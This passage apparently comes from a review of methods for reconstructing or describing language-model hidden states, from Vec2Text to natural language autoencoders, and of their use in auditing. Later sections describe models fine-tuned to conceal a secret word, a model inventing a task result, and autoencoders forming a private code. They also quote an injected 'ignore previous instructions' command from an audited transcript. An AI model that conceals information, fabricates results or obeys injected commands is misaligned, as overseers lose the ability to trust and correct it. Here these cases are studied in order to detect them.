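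Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, demonstrated this kind of guessing. They invented 200 people and fine-tuned a verbalizer on facts about them, such as each person's favorite food. They then gave it states from a Llama model that had processed the names but had never learned the facts. The verbalizer still named the right food, out of at most ten, 45% of the time. Since the states couldn't have encoded the foods, the verbalizer must have recognized the people from the states and supplied the foods itself.

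Researchers could run a similar test on Rep2Text by changing the director's name in the film passage and checking whether the reconstruction contains the new name or the real one. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test, so their scores measure what the state and the decoder's knowledge can produce together.

### Clinical text

A decoder can rely less on memorized text when the input is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues tested the Wikipedia-trained adapter on one-sentence summaries of patient notes. With Mistral-7B's states and a Qwen-2.5-14B decoder, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.41 on Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens to 0.37 on the summaries. Token overlap fell further, from 0.42 to 0.26, and the topic score fell from 0.86 to 0.64.

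The reconstructions often kept the general medical context but got the facts wrong. For a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods, fatigue and dark patches of skin, the system invented an implausible body-mass index. A reader of this output couldn't tell which details came from the hidden state.

### Vec2Text and embeddings of whole texts

Some single vectors allow much better recovery. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings. GTR-base is a search model trained to represent a whole text in one vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes this 92% rate as the method's strongest reported result.

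Their method, Vec2Text, makes a guess and then corrects it:

1. A first model generates a text from the target embedding.
2. The search model computes the embedding of that guess.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
4. The process repeats from step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

In one example, the first guess correctly named the German artist Nabo Gass but gave the wrong date and place of birth. That guess's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess had the right year, the third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

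Before correction, the first guesses were never exactly right and had a BLEU score of 31.9, compared with 97.3 after 50 rounds of correction that kept several candidate texts at each step. Longer passages are harder to recover here too. With OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, Vec2Text recovered 61% of passages averaging 32 tokens, but only 8% of those averaging 81.

Recovering the exact wording also depends on fine details of the vector. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR embeddings, search quality fell by about 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its original value.

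Zhao and colleagues adapted Vec2Text to last-token states, again with passages of up to 32 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1.

| Method | Mistral-7B, Wikipedia | Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | Mistral-7B, clinical | Llama-3.1-8B, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Text | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Vec2Text, first guess | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Vec2Text, 50 corrections | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

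The two methods perform about equally well on Wikipedia, but Vec2Text fails on clinical text, where its corrections no longer help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that differences between last-token states are a poorer guide to editing a text, which is plausible because no training objective requires texts with similar wording to have similar last-token states.

But the adapted version also had far less training. The original GTR model trained for 100 epochs on 5 million passages, while the adaptation trained for 10 epochs on the Rep2Text data. If it used the same 640,000 passages, it saw roughly one-eightieth as many examples in total. So the comparison doesn't establish that last-token states contain much less of the text than embeddings do.

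### Why a decoder gives only a lower bound

A decoder can miss information in a state, so Rep2Text's scores, after allowing for correct guesses, are a lower bound on what the states contain.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much a bound like this can change. The group first trained a decoder to reconstruct texts of up to 64 tokens from last-token states. They then generated eight reconstructions from each state and trained the decoder to make the better ones more likely. A reconstruction scored well if another model could use it to answer questions about the original's main point and details, and if it contained the right names and numbers.

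With Qwen3-4B reading the last-layer states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on the questions rose from 0.389 to 0.624. The states had not changed, so a decoder could get more from them than the lower score indicated.

Some of this gain may not reflect extra information. The same model provided the training rewards and judged the test answers, so the decoder may have learned to produce text that it scores highly. The average reconstruction grew from 29 words to 48, and the share with heavy repetition rose from 1.5% to 37%. In a shorter experiment with Qwen3-4B's own states, the same rewards left the overlap in names and numbers almost unchanged, at 0.228 compared with 0.232.

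Results on clinical summaries are clearer, because they include the score for answering without any reconstruction. Here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decoded its own states.

| Source of the answer | Name | Age within two years | Sex | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess with no text | 0% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Decoder before preference training | 0% | 49% | 96% | 38% |
| Decoder after preference training | 3% | 27% | 70% | 51% |

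The states contain information about the patient's sex, since the earlier decoder got it right 96% of the time from the same states. Preference training made the decoder better at conveying the complaint but lowered its accuracy on the patient's sex to 70% (last row), which is what guessing achieves.

In the follow-up, recovery generally improved toward the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Rep2Text did best around layer 10 of the base model. The two studies used different texts, decoders and scores, so the best layer may depend on the method as much as on the model.

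### Finding other texts with nearly the same state

A single reconstruction can't show which of its details the state determines. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look instead for many inputs that lead to nearly the same state. If all of them mention a dog but they disagree about its color, the state probably encodes the dog and not the color. For a state z, the set of matching inputs is

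B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the state that input x produces, D measures distance, and ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses. A trained decoder proposes candidate inputs, with some randomness so that they vary. The original model then processes each candidate, and only those whose states are within ε of z enter the set.

Huang and colleagues studied a small transformer that added three-digit numbers, examining its state at the equals sign after the first layer's attention. For one sum, every input that produced a matching state had 6 and 8 as its hundreds digits, in either order, and the same carry from the tens. So 612+813 and 833+620 should give nearly the same state. The model also did not reliably pass on whether a carry from the ones digits would reach the hundreds, which accounted for all of its mistakes.

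Another small transformer counted how often a letter appeared in a string. The state at the letter encoded both the letter and its count. One layer later, the state at the final colon kept the count, which was all the answer required, but largely lost the letter.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance ε. Different prompts almost surely have different states, so at ε = 0 the set would contain only the original text. InversionView ignores differences smaller than ε, although another decoder might be able to read them. The method can also overstate what a state encodes if the decoder never generates some kinds of matching input. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one of their tasks by listing the possible inputs.

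De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues applied a related method to a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (November 2026). They trained a copy of the model to write texts whose states at layer 42 point in the same direction as a given state. The reward was the cosine similarity between the two states, as computed by the original model.

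The tested states came from ordinary web text, with the average state subtracted. Similarity averaged 0.76 for a single generated text and 0.85 for the best of 64. The best match in a search through 10 million tokens of existing text averaged only 0.57, and descriptions by a natural language autoencoder also scored much lower than the generated texts. The generated texts were at most 64 tokens long, although the original state could follow as many as 511 earlier tokens. Much of a state's direction can therefore be reproduced without a long context.

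One source passage, apparently about solar power, ended with a phrase about "the productive future R&D". The generated texts all ended with similar phrases about "the promising future R&D". One about solar electricity scored 0.89, and another about offshore wind scored 0.88. In a second example, a sentence about milk from different mothers led to several texts about the bacteria in different mothers' guts.

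With a cosine of 0.88, the two vectors are about half their length apart after being scaled to the same length. Huang and colleagues allowed a distance of only a tenth in the addition task. The difference is therefore large enough for the first state to encode whether the passage was about solar power or wind, along with much of its wording.

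## Describing an ordinary state in words

A model can describe a hidden state in words instead of reconstructing a passage from it. The description doesn't need the passage's exact wording, and it can include information that isn't in the passage, such as what the model is about to write.

### Reading a state without training

Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into an unmodified model's prompt and needs no training. SelfIE, a similar 2024 method by Chen, Vondrick and Mao, also needs none. In their follow-up to Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on last-token states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same questions as for their own decoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes averaged 0.03 and SelfIE averaged 0.12.

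The states contained much more than that. LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a model to answer questions about states, scored 0.48 and 0.42 on the same texts, and Zhao and colleagues' decoder reached 0.62. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) argue that untrained reading is unreliable because internal vectors don't match ordinary input embeddings.

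### What a paragraph break encodes about the next paragraph

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) examines what Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states encode about the coming paragraph at the position where one paragraph ends and the next begins.

Continuation ParaScope copies the model's hidden states at a paragraph break into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue writing. It copies every layer, about 86,000 numbers in total, so it doesn't test a single hidden state. A second method, TAE ParaScope, uses SONAR, a text autoencoder that turns a text into 1,024 numbers and back. It trains a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the states at the break, then uses SONAR's decoder to turn the predicted vector into text.

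The table compares the results with the paragraph the model originally wrote. A judge model rated subject and details.

| Source of the new paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Empty prompt plus the first five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
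| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full original context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Measured by similarity, the states at the break are about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. TAE ParaScope usually gets the subject right but rarely the details, perhaps because a linear map predicts something like the average of all the plausible paragraphs. Continuation ParaScope misses the subject more often but is sometimes quite accurate.

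Some of this may have little to do with the future. The next paragraph of an article about volcanoes is probably about volcanoes too, so a state that encodes only the article's subject would easily do better than an empty prompt.

A test with deliberate changes of subject avoids this problem. Gemma-2-9B wrote 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, and the researchers applied Continuation ParaScope at each position near the break. The resulting texts' average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one example, similarity to the first topic fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25 at the break. The states at the break may still encode the first paragraph, because this method shows only what they lead the model to write next.

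In another experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. Pochinkov and colleagues combined layers from the two runs and found that layers 60% to 80% of the way through the model most influenced the second paragraph. The prompt had named the topic well before the paragraph break, so attention must have brought information about it to that position.

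### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model, the verbalizer, to write descriptions from which a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the state. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and computes an estimate ĥ. Neither has access to the passage that h came from.

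1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the state at each snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to compute the state from the summary.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes new descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start.

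Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, since the reward doesn't require readable English.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average state, h̄, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the scores of the paper's autoencoders for Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8.

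### What 75% of the variance means

Suppose a model's states varied equally in all d directions, following a Gaussian distribution. Rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the number of bits a description would need:

bits = (d/2) · log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

For an FVE of 0.75, the logarithm is 2, so the description needs d bits, or one per dimension. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE of 0.71 with Gemma-3-27B, whose width d is 5,376, so the formula gives about 4,800 bits.

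The released verbalizers produce only about 130 tokens per state. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so 130 tokens can carry at most 2,340 bits, even if they are random. Readable English would carry about 480 bits, using the earlier estimate of 3.7 bits per token for fiction. Most of the states' variance must therefore lie along relatively few directions, or in clusters that a short description can identify, rather than being spread equally across all directions.

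For example, suppose 100 directions account for 80% of the variance, in equal shares, and the other 5,276 account for 20%. Using two bits for each of the 100 directions, or 200 bits in all, removes 15/16 of their variance, which is 75% of the total variance.

Such a description would score 0.75 while leaving out the other 5,276 directions. If each of those stored one bit about the passage's wording, together they could specify about 290 random tokens. The score weights each direction by how much the states vary along it, not by how much text it encodes, so an FVE of 0.75 doesn't mean that the description conveys 75% of the passage.

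A high score may also come largely from the last few words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It scored 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read 12 consecutive states. A description could therefore score well without conveying anything found only earlier in the passage. The result doesn't mean that 64% of the variance encodes recent wording, because twelve tokens often reveal a text's subject as well.

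### Right theme, wrong details

Verbalizers often confabulate, producing false claims about the text. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the text was about a Korean language program's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentioned a university event promoting Korean but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's states. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

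Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can meet the training objective by identifying a state, even if it doesn't describe the state truthfully. A library's shelf mark similarly locates a book without summarizing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with a single target state. This process does not require a description to rule out other accounts of the state.

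*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims by taking 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B's states and replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. Reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined reconstruction, so the reconstruction score depends mainly on the gist.

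In Dingeto's experiments with artificial texts, all five standard training runs produced false wording that helped the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of this wording, which suggests that the original reconstructor and the model trained with it had developed a private code.

The warm start strongly affects how truthful the descriptions are. Researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries written by Claude and another on honest summaries. The two reached similar FVEs, 0.68 and 0.70, but only 0.7% of the false version's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the honest version, which had started at 21% before reinforcement learning. The false summaries still usually quoted the final token correctly, and a version trained only on the part of each summary about that token reached an FVE of 0.67, so much of the score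 may come from information about the end of the text.

These figures are much worse than those for Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because the model was smaller and had less training data. But the experiment shows that two autoencoders can have almost the same FVE and differ tenfold in how often their claims are plausible.

### Reducing false claims

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy. A judge model compared each description with the text and with likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Using this reward for the last 50 rounds of training substantially improved accuracy. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The description for the Korean language event now mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is correct but less informative.

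On clinical summaries, Zhao and colleagues' preference-trained decoder invented patient names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions, but it almost never recovered the real name.

Dingeto changes the model so that its states are easier to read. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen content from the states, which pushes the model to keep that content readable. In Pythia-160M, 44% of the context words named by a new verbalizer were then correct, compared with 6% without this training. A probe on the same states was considerably more precise than the verbalizer, so the descriptions still left out or distorted available content. The method requires further training of the model, so it doesn't help with reading the states of an unmodified one.

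### Does the verbalizer only rewrite the text?

A verbalizer might only reconstruct the nearby text and comment on it, a possibility critics call text inversion. An auditor would then learn nothing from its description that they couldn't learn from the text itself.

The best reply comes from experiments on models trained to conceal a word. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to hint at "moon", one at "ship" and one at "snow", without saying the word. They then used verbalizers trained on the original models to describe the copies' hidden states. One prompt asked, "Answer with a single word only. What is the secret word in this text?" At the same token of this prompt, the descriptions for the three Gemma-3-12B copies were about the moon, word associations for "ship", and snow and ice, respectively.

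In the parts of the input that were identical for all three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Rewriting the text can't explain this, because the text was the same and contained none of the words.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's states from those of a copy fine-tuned to conceal a word, then used a verbalizer to describe the difference. This recovered the concealed word for most of the copies they tested.

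For a different kind of evidence, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and a book's period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its states than when given the text. Simply rewriting the text would be unlikely to improve accuracy.

So verbalizers can report content that the text doesn't state. But fine-tuning made the concealed word relevant to every conversation, whereas an ordinary passage may mention a name only once. Recovering the concealed word is therefore weak evidence that a verbalizer can recover such a name.

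### Which positions are worth describing

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every position in four collections of transcripts. A judge model then classified each description by whether it concerned the threat an auditor would look for.

They also trained a simple ranker to choose which positions to describe. It uses only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it is in the user's message or the model's reply, not the states. In the table, an audit succeeds if at least one description concerns the threat, and success rates are relative to the rate from describing every position.

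| Transcripts | Positions with a relevant description | Success with the ranker's top 5% | Success with a random 5% | Ranker's top 5%, three relevant descriptions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (OpenPromptInjection) | 13–25% | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Concealed words | 16–30% | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Lies (Liars' Bench) | 1–2% | 81.3% | – | – |
| Hijacking attacks (Tensor Trust) | 68–86% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

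The high rates for Tensor Trust are misleading because the judge's question also applied to models following their ordinary instructions. In the other three collections, most descriptions were unrelated to the threat. The typical OpenPromptInjection transcript has 143 positions, so the top 5% is about seven descriptions.

One OpenPromptInjection transcript contains a film review followed by an attacker's text. The description of the state at the word "of" in the review is about a film quiz and includes a prediction that "tears" will follow "smiles and". The description at "instructions", thirty tokens later, includes a command to ignore previous instructions. The earlier state couldn't have encoded the attack because the attack came later in the text. Within the user's message, descriptions inside the attacker's text were 13 to 66 times as likely to be relevant as those outside it.

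The ranker had learned from labeled transcripts in the same collection, where the threat tends to occur in the same part of the conversation. The ranker might do worse when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. The judge checked only whether a description was relevant, not whether it was true.

### One state or several

Even a well-chosen single position may not yield a relevant description. In the three collections where relevant descriptions were uncommon, the position the ranker placed first had one in about half of the transcripts on average. The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole passage, but its description may be mostly about the final phrase.

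The gist of a text can be much easier to recover from many positions combined than from one. Dingeto's linear probes recovered it with a chance-corrected accuracy of about 18% from a single position and about 50% from the average of the states at many positions. For specific facts, their chance-corrected accuracy from a single position was about 6%.

Averaging hidden states helps only with content that many of them share. Suppose an auditor averages 16 states that contain unrelated noise of equal size. The noise shrinks to a quarter of its original size, while a feature present in all 16 states keeps its full strength and so becomes four times as strong relative to the noise. But a feature present in only one state shrinks to a sixteenth, which makes it harder to detect because it is now only a quarter as strong relative to the noise as it was before.

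Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. When Qwen3-8B invented a result for a task it couldn't complete, averaging over the invented passage made descriptions more likely to reveal the invention, until the window extended beyond that passage. The concealed words were most readable at the start of the model's reply, where any averaging made them harder to recover.

Describing several states separately avoids this dilution and makes it possible to check the descriptions for consistency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore trust recurring themes more than isolated details. But their Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens per state, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

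A detail repeated in the descriptions of neighboring states is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If the states encode only that a text is about a Korean dynasty, the same verbalizer may name the dynasty's most famous king each time, even if the text never mentions him.
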